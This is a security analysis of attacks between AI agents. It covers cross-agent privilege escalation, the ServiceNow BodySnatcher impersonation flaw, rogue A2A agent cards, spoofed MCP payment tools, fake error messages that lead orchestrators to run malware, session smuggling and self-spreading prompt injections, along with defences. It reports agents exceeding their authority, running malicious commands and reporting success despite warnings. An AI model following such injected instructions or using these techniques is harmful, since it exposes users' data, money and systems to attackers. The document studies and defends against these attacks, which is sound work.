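Pillar calls its finding the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, but there are earlier candidates. In September 2025, Willison (2025) drew attention to work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on coding agents that share a developer's computer. Many of these agents can no longer edit their own security settings, but Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger's account of the work, explains how one compromised agent can remove another's restrictions by rewriting its settings. His examples include the widely used GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, described experiments with the same technique in March and credited Rehberger after discovering his earlier work. In AppOmni's study, published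 nine months before Pillar's, one commercial agent recruited another through a feature built for that purpose.

These researchers attacked products they had set up themselves, whereas adk-python was a live system that Google ran and any outsider could reach. Google's production system contained the flaw, but Lisichkin tested the link between the agents in a replica, so "exploitation in production" overstates the result. It is more accurate to say that, among these cases, Pillar's is the first in which researchers found such a path between agents in a named organisation's live system.

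The faulty check was not new either. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher RyotaK told Anthropic in January that its Claude Code action for GitHub would start for any account whose name marked it as a bot, although it was meant to respond only to people with write access to the repository. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days. GMO Flatt Security, RyotaK's employer, warned that an attacker could use injected text to abuse the agent's broad default permissions. This case involved only one agent, so it doesn't challenge Pillar's claim, but it shows that a check which accepted a bot's status as proof of a person's wishes existed months before anyone reported the problem at Google.

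### Measuring an action against the request

In both the ServiceNow and Google cases, agents did things that nobody with the proper authority had asked for. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, turn that observation into a definition. For a user's request q, let T(q) be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including everything the call or message contains. An agent commits privilege escalation if, at any step while the system is working on q, it takes an action a such that

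a ∉ T(q)

which means that a is not in the minimal set. The administrator in AppOmni's test wanted one ticket summarised. Reading that ticket belongs to T(q), and copying a different one into it does not.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated another confused deputy in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for locks, but it broadcasts the request, and the agent that controls the lock unlocks the door. A web search requires neither the message nor the unlocking, so both agents commit privilege escalation, and the search agent does so as soon as it broadcasts the request. The researchers found that a search agent without hidden instructions could set off the same sequence if it retrieved web content containing a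 prompt injection.

These requests were easy to judge because what they required was clear. Suppose instead that an employee at Larkfield asks an agent to resolve a complaint about a broken kettle. The agent must read the order, and then either a refund or a new kettle would settle the complaint. There are two minimal sets, one with the refund and one with the replacement. If T(q) contains only what the two sets share, the agent may read the order, but providing either remedy would be privilege escalation. If T(q) contains everything in either set, the agent may give the customer both. Larkfield could choose one remedy in advance, but the better choice may depend on what the order says.

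Data that the agent finds during the task makes this harder. The customer's file might contain a note asking for replacements to go to a new address. Sending the kettle there belongs in T(q) if the customer has moved house but not if a thief wrote the note, and the note could read the same in both cases. Ji and colleagues concede that T(q) is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance", where an oracle is an imagined source that always gives the right answer. They also assume that agents exceed the set only when an attacker prompts them to. Without that assumption, an agent that opened one order too many by mistake would count as committing privilege escalation.

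The definition works less well when the person had no right to make the request. If a website visitor asks Larkfield to email some text to an address, the request requires sending the email, so that action belongs to T(q) even though it uses Dana's account. Microsoft calls other people's use of a maker's login privilege escalation because it compares the action with the requester's rights, not with the request as this definition does. Ji and colleagues count malicious users among their attackers, but in their example a guest's command to open the door gets mixed into a homeowner's request to read messages. They judge the result by what the homeowner wanted. For a visitor acting alone, somebody would first have to decide which requests that visitor may make.

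The definition is therefore most useful after the fact, or in a test where researchers have fixed the right answer beforehand. A program monitoring a live system can't look up T(q), so the defence that Ji and colleagues built uses rules about where information came from and which tools it may lead to.

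## How attackers impersonate a trusted user or agent

Impersonation is a failure of authentication, in which a system mistakes the attacker for somebody else. In most of the confused-deputy attacks described so far, the software correctly identified its caller. If a website visitor could pass as Dana to Larkfield's records agent, authorisation would still work as designed, but it would give the visitor access to any file that Dana may open.

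End-user credentials protect a company only if the system has identified the right user, so they don't help against impersonation. An impersonator may also be able to choose whose permissions to use, and will usually want an administrator's.

### A shared secret and an email address

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher behind the planted ticket, found a serious flaw of this kind in ServiceNow's software in October 2025. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420. Costello's account, AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, begins with Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which matches each message to a fixed workflow called a topic, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket.

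Companies can connect ServiceNow's Virtual Agent to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can file a ticket without logging in to ServiceNow. Two other checks replace the login. The chat platform sends a secret that serves as a password for the connection. ServiceNow also links the chat user to a ServiceNow account and applies that account's permissions.

When ServiceNow extended its chatbot's interface to AI agents, it added new connections with two weak checks. Every customer's system shipped with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it on any system where these connections were active. The step that linked a sender to a user account required only an email address, with no password or second factor. An attacker who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages that ServiceNow treated as the administrator's.

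Each weakness alone did limited harm. A caller with the secret but no valid email address remained unauthenticated, and a caller with only an address couldn't get past the request for the secret. Costello judged that even the two together were of little use to an attacker who used the chatbot in the ordinary way. If the company let its chatbot hand conversations to people, the attacker could send support staff a message that appeared to come from a colleague, perhaps asking for a new account. But replies went to a preset address the attacker didn't control, so the attacker couldn't answer questions.

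### A second entrance to the same function

The flaw became critical because ServiceNow had built a route for agents to call one another over A2A. The A2A interface requires a ServiceNow account, and Costello found no way around that login. After a caller logs in, the interface converts the request into Virtual Agent's format and puts it in Virtual Agent's queue. A topic that customers can't open in the usual design tool then runs whichever AI agent the request specifies.

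The login on the A2A interface was sound, but Virtual Agent's own interface could reach the same topic without an account. Costello wrote a request in the format that the A2A interface would have produced and sent it through Virtual Agent's interface while impersonating an administrator, and the topic ran the agent.

A check inside the topic might not have stopped this attack. The calling user needed permission to run the agent, but ServiceNow took the user's identity from the linking step, so it checked the administrator's permissions and found them sufficient. Moving a check closer to the tool helps against impersonation only if the tool receives new proof of who is asking, such as a token bound to one user and one tool.

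Attackers could also run agents that a company had never deployed to a chat channel, because an agent only had to be active. A company that had installed ServiceNow's example agents could therefore have been exposed without deploying any of them. According to AppOmni, the general belief had been that, outside testing, an agent could run only in a channel where the company had enabled Now Assist.

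One of these example agents could create records in any table of the database. Costello posed as an administrator and got it to create a new user with the administrator role, then logged in as that user through the ordinary password reset. The agent's tool was set to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see these requests because the replies went elsewhere, so he waited a few seconds each time and sent an approval. ServiceNow accepted the approvals because they appeared to come from the same administrator. A confirmation step could have alerted a real administrator to an action they hadn't asked for in AppOmni's earlier attack with the planted ticket, but it didn't stop this attack because Costello was confirming his own requests.

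Requiring everyone to sign in through the company's central login would not have been a reliable defence either, because the attacker could have asked the agent to enable direct login for the new account. Costello also points out that an attacker might not need to log in at all, because the agent could build a new, unprotected interface to the company's data.

### The repair, and what customers still have to configure

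MITRE (2026) lists the flaw in its vulnerability catalogue with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which is "critical". Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow repaired it and emailed customers on 30 October, and the catalogue entry followed on 12 January 2026. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) had covered it in the trade press by 14 January.

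The flaw affected two products:

| Product | Earliest versions with the repair |
|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

AppOmni and MITRE disagree on whether the problem in Now Assist AI Agents began at version 5.0.24 or 5.0.26. AppOmni also says customers in ServiceNow's cloud don't need to do anything, but MITRE's catalogue entry says some hosted customers with "unique configurations" received a separate update, as did customers who run the software themselves. A company with an unusual set-up should therefore check its version.

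There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in an attack. In the catalogue entry, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on 14 January, only two days after the flaw became public. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reported none. But an attack before the repair could have been hard to recognise, because ServiceNow would have processed the attacker's messages under the victim's account.

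AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date but offers no comparison to support the ranking. The flaws behind it, a secret shared by all customers and a link based on an email address, would be bad mistakes even in software without a language model. The agent greatly increased what an attacker could do with them, from sending a misleading message to taking over the whole system. AppOmni similarly describes agents as amplifying traditional flaws.

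ServiceNow changed the secrets and removed the powerful example agent. AppOmni thinks these changes fix only one case, because a customer's own code or a third-party product could still link callers to accounts by email address alone. A new secret would then protect the company only until someone stole it. Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed.

AppOmni's main recommendation is to require a second factor, preferably an authenticator app, when a caller links to an account. This would have stopped the BodySnatcher attack at the impersonation stage. However, administrators can easily get the setting wrong, because a script carries out the linking and selecting the stricter option has no effect unless that script performs the additional check. AppOmni also advises companies to approve agents before deployment and deactivate those they no longer use.

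### Agents that advertise themselves

An attacker can also misrepresent an agent by exaggerating the skills listed on its A2A agent card, and a calling agent may then send a task to the wrong agent. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes what happened when a researcher at SpiderLabs, the security company's research team, put a dishonest card among honest ones.

A researcher built a host agent that receives the user's question and chooses one of four other agents to handle it. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue agent. The rogue agent's card described it as very good at everything and included an instruction to always pick it. When the researcher asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars, the host's model wrote in its reasoning that the currency agent was the most appropriate, but it chose the rogue agent anyway.

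The rogue agent would then receive whatever the user had included in the request. It could also return a false answer, such as an exchange rate changed too slightly to notice. The researcher compares this to an old attack on office networks, in which one compromised machine gets the others to send their traffic through it. An attacker who controls a minor agent would normally see only that agent's tasks, but might also receive tasks meant for other agents by improving the minor agent's advertisement.

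All four agents in the demonstration were dummies with prewritten replies on the researcher's own computer, and the write-up reports only one question to one unnamed model, so it can't show how often the trick works. The rogue card also combined a false claim with an instruction, and the model's reasoning referred to both, so it isn't clear whether the false claim alone would have been enough. An instruction in a card is a prompt injection, and a host that ignored such instructions might still rely on an exaggerated list of skills.

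The attacker also needs a place on the host's list of agents. The researcher assumed that the attacker had already broken into a listed agent or could add a new one. How hard that is depends on how the host finds agents. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* describes catalogues that a company or a public marketplace might run, and hosts whose developers enter each agent's details by hand. A stranger could join an open marketplace more easily than a list that Larkfield's staff maintain.

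The rogue agent in this test used its own identity. The host chose it by name and reached it, so an identity check would have succeeded. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* warns of a different attack, in which the attacker clones a legitimate agent. Ghumare describes a version where the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where callers send requests. A host looking for Larkfield's records agent would find the copied card and send customers' details to the attacker. An identity check could help prevent this.

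### Two payment tools with the same name

Anbiaee and colleagues measured a similar problem in MCP, where a client connected to several servers may find two tools with the same name. To test which one it would call, they connected their own client to a server that represented a bank's approved payment provider and to an attacker's server. Both servers offered a payment tool with the same name, and the attacker's version returned a convincing approval. They gave the client the same payment task 100 times in each set-up.

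| How the client chose a tool | What the researchers arranged | Payments sent to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed list | Genuine server listed first | 0 |
| First match in a fixed list | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the genuine server first | 0 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 |
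| Best match between task and description | Genuine tool had the more reassuring description | 0 |
| Best match between task and description | Attacker's tool had the more reassuring description | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Both tools had identical descriptions | 52 |

The results of 0 and 100 came from fixed rules that give the same answer every time, so running them 100 times shows little more than running them once. The result of 52 is about what tossing a coin would produce. The experiment shows that a client which chooses by name, order or description cannot reliably distinguish the bank's tool from a copy. It does not estimate how often real payments are misdirected.

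The attacker needed a server that the client had already connected to, but no stolen password. The researchers wrote their own rules for choosing a tool and did not test a commercial product. If an administrator had configured the client to send payments only to the bank's server, the attacker's tool would not have been a candidate. Anbiaee and colleagues propose, as future work, tying each tool's identity to its provider with a cryptographic signature.

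The July 2026 version of MCP, released after the test, does not solve this problem. Naming the client in each request helps the server, but does not help the client determine which of two tools with the same name belongs to the bank.

### Why two comparisons disagree about A2A

The payment test is the only part of the study by Anbiaee and colleagues that measures anything. In the rest, they judged twelve weaknesses in MCP, A2A and two less established protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. They gave each weakness a likelihood L and an impact I, from 1 for low to 3 for high, and calculated the risk as

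R = L × I

A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A weakness of medium likelihood and medium impact scores 4, a medium risk. The ratings are informed opinions based on specifications and design documents, because the researchers had few public deployments and no record of incidents to draw on.

A2A came out in the middle of this scale. Anbiaee and colleagues credit it with using established web standards for logins and tokens, which limit how far an attacker can get. They criticise it for not requiring an independent issuer to vouch for the claims in an agent card, for allowing two agents to use the same name, and for not requiring agents to log in again after their capabilities change.

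Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) judged A2A much more harshly in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*. They compared it with two other protocols, CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), on fourteen weaknesses, and marked it vulnerable to all twelve that could apply to it. Their reasons include that A2A sets no maximum lifetime for tokens and requires no second factor for sensitive actions such as payments.

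A2A lets each company decide how strictly its agents check callers, and the two teams that rated it disagree mostly about what to count. Louck and colleagues rate A2A by the minimum the protocol requires, while Anbiaee and colleagues give it some credit for the login standards that companies will probably use with it. Louck and colleagues' stricter approach is more useful to someone connecting to an unknown agent. For two agents inside Larkfield, Larkfield's own settings matter more than either rating.

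Louck and colleagues did not test A2A, but their summary lists its twelve weaknesses as "confirmed" and gives it an exposure score of 12, against 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. The three scores aren't comparable, because the A2A score comes entirely from earlier literature, while the other two come partly from experiments.

The most direct evidence on impersonation comes from experiments on CORAL, a framework in which agents exchange messages through a central server. In all 50 trials, the project's published server software accepted a client that knew the session's identifier but presented the wrong key. It also accepted an invented agent that didn't belong to the session, again in all 50 trials. In both cases, the impostor could read the session's messages. The server rejected every altered or repeated message and kept separate sessions apart. This is solid evidence about one program, but other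 protocols may not have the same flaw.

The researchers simulated ACP with only some of its message signatures enforced, to represent a company that leaves optional protection off. Altered and repeated messages got through. The simulation does not measure how many companies leave this protection off. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, ACP had merged into A2A three months before the study appeared.

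### Permissions that outlive their cancellation

Both teams worry that an agent may keep access after a company has withdrawn it. Suppose Larkfield lets a delivery firm's agent call its records agent, then ends the contract. If the records agent accepts any unexpired token without checking whether Larkfield has cancelled access in its main system, the firm's agent can keep reading addresses until its token expires.

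Louck and colleagues argue that A2A is prone to this because it has no central way to tell every agent that a token is no longer valid. Agents may also keep using an old copy of a card after its owner has changed it. Anbiaee and colleagues make the milder criticism that A2A supports replacing tokens but doesn't require it. Neither team measured how long access lasts in a working A2A system, which would depend largely on how long each company's tokens remain valid.

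A long-lived token also helps impersonators, though the delivery firm's own agent isn't one, since Larkfield knows whose agent it is. A2A commonly uses bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, so a thief who copies the firm's token can pass as its agent for as long as the token works.

### What signed agent cards change

Both comparisons criticise A2A for unsigned agent cards, but the protocol now supports signing them. Ghumare explains that version 0.3 added a field for signatures in July 2025, and that version 1.0 specified how to create and check them. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the signature, then signs it with a private key. A caller obtains the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the address in the card since the publisher signed it.

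According to *card signing*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, the signature on an agent's card still works after a caller has stored the card or received it through a registry. Ordinary web encryption only secures the connection while the caller downloads the card.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that under version 1.0, publishers may sign their cards but don't have to, and callers should verify a signature if there is one. An attacker could therefore substitute a false card without a signature, and this would work on any caller that accepts unsigned cards. Ghumare notes that the project's Python software includes a checker that raises an error when a signature is missing, but a developer has to add it to the agent.

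A valid signature on a card shows that whoever holds a certain key approved that exact card. This description, from Ghumare, is narrower and more accurate than those of the Agentic AI Foundation and the Linux Foundation, which both describe signed cards as a way to verify identity. The caller must still decide whether the key belongs to the company it wants to deal with and whether to trust that company with the task. The operator also has to decide which signers to accept and what happens when one withdraws a key or a card.

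Other rules in version 1.0 address some of the remaining complaints. One says that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task, which addresses a mistake close to the one Louck and colleagues found in CORAL's server. Under another, an agent that pauses to ask for a credential may not assume the credential also covers later messages about the same task. These rules limit what an agent can do with access it has already received, but they don't supply the central cancellation signal that Louck and colleagues found missing.

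Signing agent cards would do little against the rogue agent in the SpiderLabs test. An attacker who had added a new agent to the host's list could sign its card with their own key, and the exaggerated claims about the agent's skills would carry a valid signature. If the attacker had instead broken into an existing agent, the signature would help only if the signing key was stored elsewhere. A host that accepted only known signers would reject the new agent, but it would still pass a trusted signer's card to its model, including any instructions in the description.

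## Why models obey messages from other agents

A host that accepts only trusted signers limits which agents can send it messages, but how it acts on those messages depends on its model. People use the word "trust" for two different things, the software rule that accepts or rejects a caller and the model's tendency to follow the caller's instructions.

Suppose Larkfield sets its records agent to accept requests only from the support agent, a rule an administrator can change in a minute. If the support agent then asks for every address in the customer files, the records agent's model has to judge whether the request makes sense. That judgement depends on the model's training and instructions, and no setting makes it reliable. In the Google case, GitHub accepted the triage agent's comment under its rule, and the model behind the maintainers' agent then followed the instructions in the comment.

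Models also follow instructions planted in web pages and emails, so a model that obeys another agent isn't necessarily more likely to obey agents than other sources. To test whether it is, researchers have to send the same request from an agent and from other sources, then compare how often the model complies.

### The same command from a user, a document and an agent

In July 2025, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models to run a command that would install malware and give an attacker control of the computer (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025). The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models.

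In the user test, the researchers typed the command to an agent that could run programs on the machine through a terminal. In the document test, they hid the command in a file as white text on a white background, and an innocent user asked a question that led the agent to read the file. In the fellow-agent test, the agent that read the file had no terminal, but it could ask a second agent that had one to run the command.

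| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| A user | 17 |
| A document | 15 |
| A fellow agent | 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the command when it was in the document, and Llama 4 refused it both there and when the user sent it. All three ran it when another agent sent it. In the document and agent tests, the user still got a correct answer to the question, with no sign that anything else had happened.

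These counts make the attacks look more reliable than they were. The researchers tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. An attack that succeeded 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of working at least once in 18 independent attempts. The success rates for single wordings are more informative. The most effective wording succeeded 78% of the time through a document and 100% through a fellow agent.

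Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. They argue that trust between agents was the only relevant difference between their tests, but the wording of the request and the model's role also differed. When the command came from a user or a document, it was accompanied by pressure, such as a demand to run it immediately or to ignore everything the model knew. In the test between agents, the first agent passed on only the command, which removed some of the clearest signs of an attack. The second agent's job was solely to execute instructions from the agent that called it.

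A smaller test by the same team gives another reason for doubt. They gave three of the models a single tool, which checks whether another computer responds on a network. A user or a document could get all three to run the malicious command by attaching it to a network address. The fellow agent's request failed with all three because the receiving model extracted the address and dropped the rest. If models simply trusted agents more than people, the fellow agent's request should have worked at least as well as the user's.

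When the researchers replaced that tool with a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the fellow agent's request again succeeded with all three models. Their phrase "capability implies permission" fits these results better than trust does, because the models tended to use a tool for whatever the message asked if the tool could do it. In the user test, five models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

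A cleaner experiment would change only the stated sender and keep the text, the agent's role and its tools the same. Until someone runs one, it is safer to conclude that a model working for another agent seldom checks whether the work is legitimate.

### A false error report

Requests pass from a calling agent to the agent it calls, and results come back the other way. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the results. Their attacker controls a file or web page but none of the agents. The simplest version works like this:

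1. A user asks a group of agents to show what a file contains.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files.
3. The file contains a fake error message, according to which the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program.
4. The reading agent reports this error to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator tells a third agent to run the file, and the attacker gains control of the computer.

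By the fourth step, the attacker's text looks like a progress report from another agent. Orchestrators need such reports to recover from errors such as a broken link or a missing password. Triedman and colleagues describe the agent that reads the attacker's text as an example of Hardy's confused deputy, because it passes on the attacker's request under its own name.

They tested three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Their main experiment used a web page that led the agents to download the malicious file. They ran each pairing of a model with an orchestrator 60 times, with ten runs for each combination of two phrasings of the user's request and three fake errors. For comparison, they asked the systems directly to run harmful code.

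| Model | Ran harmful code on direct request (average) | Refused direct request (average) | Ran harmful code after visiting the web page (range across orchestrators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 72% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 86% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 0% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 0% | 2–60% |

The strongest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which never ran the code when a user asked it to, but did so in more than half the trials when the request came through the web page. The Gemini results are less clear because those models often obeyed the user too.

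Triedman and colleagues report average success rates for the web page of 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. At least one of these averages, the 58% for an orchestrator that calls agents in a fixed order, must be wrong, because the lowest of the four model results behind it is 60%.

The second baseline, a set of three older prompt injections, succeeded in no more than 1% of runs. The route the text took doesn't fully explain the large gap, because the fake error was also a different text, written to exploit how these systems recover from failure. None of the baselines gave the same fake error to a single agent that could both read and run files. That test would show how much the group of agents added to the attack's success.

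Some of the logged failures could only happen with more than one agent, because one agent's caution never reached the agent that acted. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator then had the code run. In another run, one agent refused to write harmful code, a file-reading agent wrote some with a comment not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

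### A rogue agent that asks questions

Those experiments exposed honest agents to hostile text. In 2025, Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks examined an attack it called "agent session smuggling", in which one of the agents is itself malicious. A session is a series of messages in which both agents remember what came before.

The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. For market news, it called a research assistant run by the attacker. In the Copilot Studio attack, the call went the other way, from the attacker's agent to the victim's.

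In one demonstration, the research assistant answered a request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. In replying, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant claimed it needed further steps before it could finish, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

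A rogue agent can read each of the model's replies and adjust its next message, whereas an attacker who plants text in a document has to guess in advance what will persuade the model. Unit 42's two demonstrations show only that the attack can work, because Unit 42 reports no success rates and did not compare the method with a single malicious message. It had not seen attackers use the method in practice.

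Unit 42 states that the work "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself" and that any protocol with a memory of recent messages would have the same problem. This is fair, since A2A carried the messages correctly and the financial assistant's model acted on them. As Unit 42 acknowledges, a signed agent card can't stop a trusted agent from attacking its partners.

Unit 42 considers MCP less exposed to this attack, because MCP servers usually keep no history and don't run a model of their own. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), however, argues that MCP's design amplifies such attacks. In the version it analyses, a server can request text completions from the client's model. A malicious server could therefore send the model its own prompt and read the answer, without waiting for the model to call a tool. The attack would still depend on the model complying with the prompt.

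### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

If one agent can pass an attacker's instruction to another, the instruction might spread further. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes injected text that tells each agent to copy it into whatever the agent sends next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), a similar text spread through the email assistants of a simulated company. Triedman and colleagues reported that groups of agents running on GPT-4o took the harmful action more than 80% of the time.

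Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL have since studied a slower route. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that instructions can spread through the files where agents keep standing instructions, and can outlast the conversation that put them there. A one-paragraph warning reduced the spread to almost nothing, which suggests that part of the problem is that nobody tells agents to be careful with such text.

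Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, applies the idea to systems that combine several protocols. In what he calls "protocol pivoting", an attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something behind another. Antipov (2026) describes the chain in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a Russian news report. An injection reaches one agent, which sends it on as an ordinary work request. Because the request comes from inside the company, the next component may check it less strictly than an external one. The chain may end at an MCP server that stores credentials and can reach internal systems.

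Mohiuddin's best evidence concerns that last link. In May 2026 he argued that MCP servers had a common structural weakness, and he predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. In an October update, quoted in Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026), he wrote that five organisations had repaired it after his reports. The servers accepted a web address from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it led, so anyone who influenced the agent could direct the server to internal systems.

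| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| Google | Published an advisory that rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin; added checks on where requests may go |
| JPMorgan Chase | Confirmed the flaw and repaired it, according to Mohiuddin, who gives it medium severity |
| Weaviate, a database company | Restricted the affected settings to Google's own addresses, according to Mohiuddin |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Repaired its server for public data, according to Mohiuddin |
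| The city of Tangerang, Indonesia | Repaired its server, according to Mohiuddin |

JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching pages, one that checked the address against an approved list and one that fetched anything. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, had unresolved problems.

Five separate fixes are good evidence for his prediction of a recurring programming mistake, but they don't measure how readily models obey one another. A server that fetches any address will do so whether the address comes from a trusted agent, a compromised one or a person. Antipov's headline, which translates as "AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP's trusted links", therefore goes further than the confirmed flaws justify. The flaws show what an attacker could reach if models passed the instruction along. The laboratory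 experiments are meant to measure how often models would do so.

### Whether better training has reduced the effect

The models in the two main experiments are old by late 2026, and no published study appears to have repeated either comparison on their current successors. Developers have worked to reduce prompt injection since then, so the old success rates are a poor guide to how a new model would behave. Newer models probably handle some kinds of message better, but have probably improved much less on others.

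One common approach is to train a model to rank its sources, so that it follows its developer and user when a web page contradicts them. This could help an agent that delegates a task and receives an attacker's text as the result. In Unit 42's logs, for example, the rogue agent's questions reached the financial assistant as responses to a tool call. A model that treated such responses as information rather than orders would have had less reason to buy the shares.

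The same training helps less when an agent receives a request from another agent. When Larkfield's help agent asks the support agent to send a manual, the support agent receives the message where it would normally receive a user's request, and the message contradicts no higher-ranking instruction. Developers can't train away this obedience, because a support agent that distrusted every such message would be safe but would defeat the purpose of connecting the agents.

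Greater ability doesn't clearly help either. In a small sample of seven open models, Lupinacci and colleagues found that the three largest resisted malicious instructions from users and documents better than the four smaller ones, but all seven obeyed another agent. Triedman and colleagues used a malicious local file to steal data in Crew AI. The attack succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and in 23% or 42% with the less capable GPT-4o mini, depending on which model powered the other agents. The researchers think that better orchestrators follow long sequences of steps more reliably, including an attacker's.

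The Google case is a more recent hint, since the triage agent's model complied only when the request looked routine. Training may well have made models better at spotting text that sounds like an attack, but a message that another agent has rewritten as a plain work order doesn't sound like one.

Warnings in an agent's instructions have the same weakness, although the result from Anthropic and EPFL suggests they are well worth adding. A warning takes little effort to add, but the model has to recognise the case it describes, and an attacker can reword a message until the model doesn't. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and concluded that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement. The alternative is to enforce limits outside the model.

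### How closely the experiments resemble real systems

Lupinacci and colleagues gave their agents a terminal, ordinary user rights on a standard Linux machine and only brief advice to work securely. They also put the whole injection in one passage of the document to make the agent more likely to retrieve it. These conditions favour the attacker, but they are plausible for programming. Jha and colleagues describe coding agents that run commands on a developer's computer, and more autonomous ones whose work a person reviews only when it is finished.

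The setup that Triedman and colleagues tested resembles an office less closely. The support agent at Larkfield has an email tool and no terminal, so it could not install malware even if its model followed an instruction to do so. Triedman and colleagues also chose frameworks that run with little configuration, which excluded many of the customisable ones aimed at businesses. A company using those might add confirmations or restrict which agents each agent can call.

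Having all the agents under one administrator gives some protection, and Palo Alto Networks considers session smuggling less likely in that situation. But it protects only against rogue agents. The attacks with the hidden document and the fake error involved no rogue agents, and the attacker only had to get one agent to read some text. Larkfield controls all three of its agents but could still be attacked this way, because it reads complaints from strangers.

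The attacks on ServiceNow and Google's repository are closer to real use, but neither study compared the agent's message with the same message from a person.

The laboratory tests may also underestimate the danger of requests that look harmless. They measured whether models would run malware or open a computer to an attacker, which a well-trained model might recognise as harmful. Someone abusing Larkfield's support agent would ask it to send an ordinary email, and a model that refused all the malware in these experiments could still comply.

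## Switching connections off

If Larkfield stops its support agent from accepting connections, the help agent can't pass it anything. This blocks everyone, whether a website visitor, a resentful employee or an honest colleague. The wording of a request makes no difference, because no model has to judge it.

Disconnecting the support agent reduces the number of people who can use Dana's authority, but it doesn't change the agent itself. The agent's email tool still uses Dana's login, and anyone who can message the agent directly can still have it send email as her. Marcus, the departing employee with editor access, would lose little except a way to hide what he does.

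### Refusing calls, hiding an agent and separating groups

In Copilot Studio, an agent's settings page has an option called "Let other agents connect to and use this one", which Microsoft documents as on by default. Turning it off blocks only incoming connections. Larkfield therefore has to turn it off on the support agent, because turning it off on the help agent would not stop the help agent from calling others. Microsoft doesn't explain whether this also ends existing connections, so an administrator who relies on it should send a test request from the calling agent afterwards.

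A company can hide an agent from ServiceNow's automatic search by turning off the agent's Discoverable switch. When the switch is on, the software can invoke the agent if it matches what a user has said, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*. AppOmni found in 2025 that publishing an agent turned the switch on, and ServiceNow's page from March 2026 doesn't state a default. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* describes a broader setting that controls discovery throughout Virtual Agent. If an administrator sets it to "NEVER", the chatbot answers questions without any agents. By default, a router decides whether to use them.

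Hiding an agent protects it less than refusing calls to it. An orchestrator can't pick an agent that is missing from its list, but a program set up to call a specific agent doesn't need the list. The BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow could reach any active agent, which is a good reason to deactivate unwanted agents completely.

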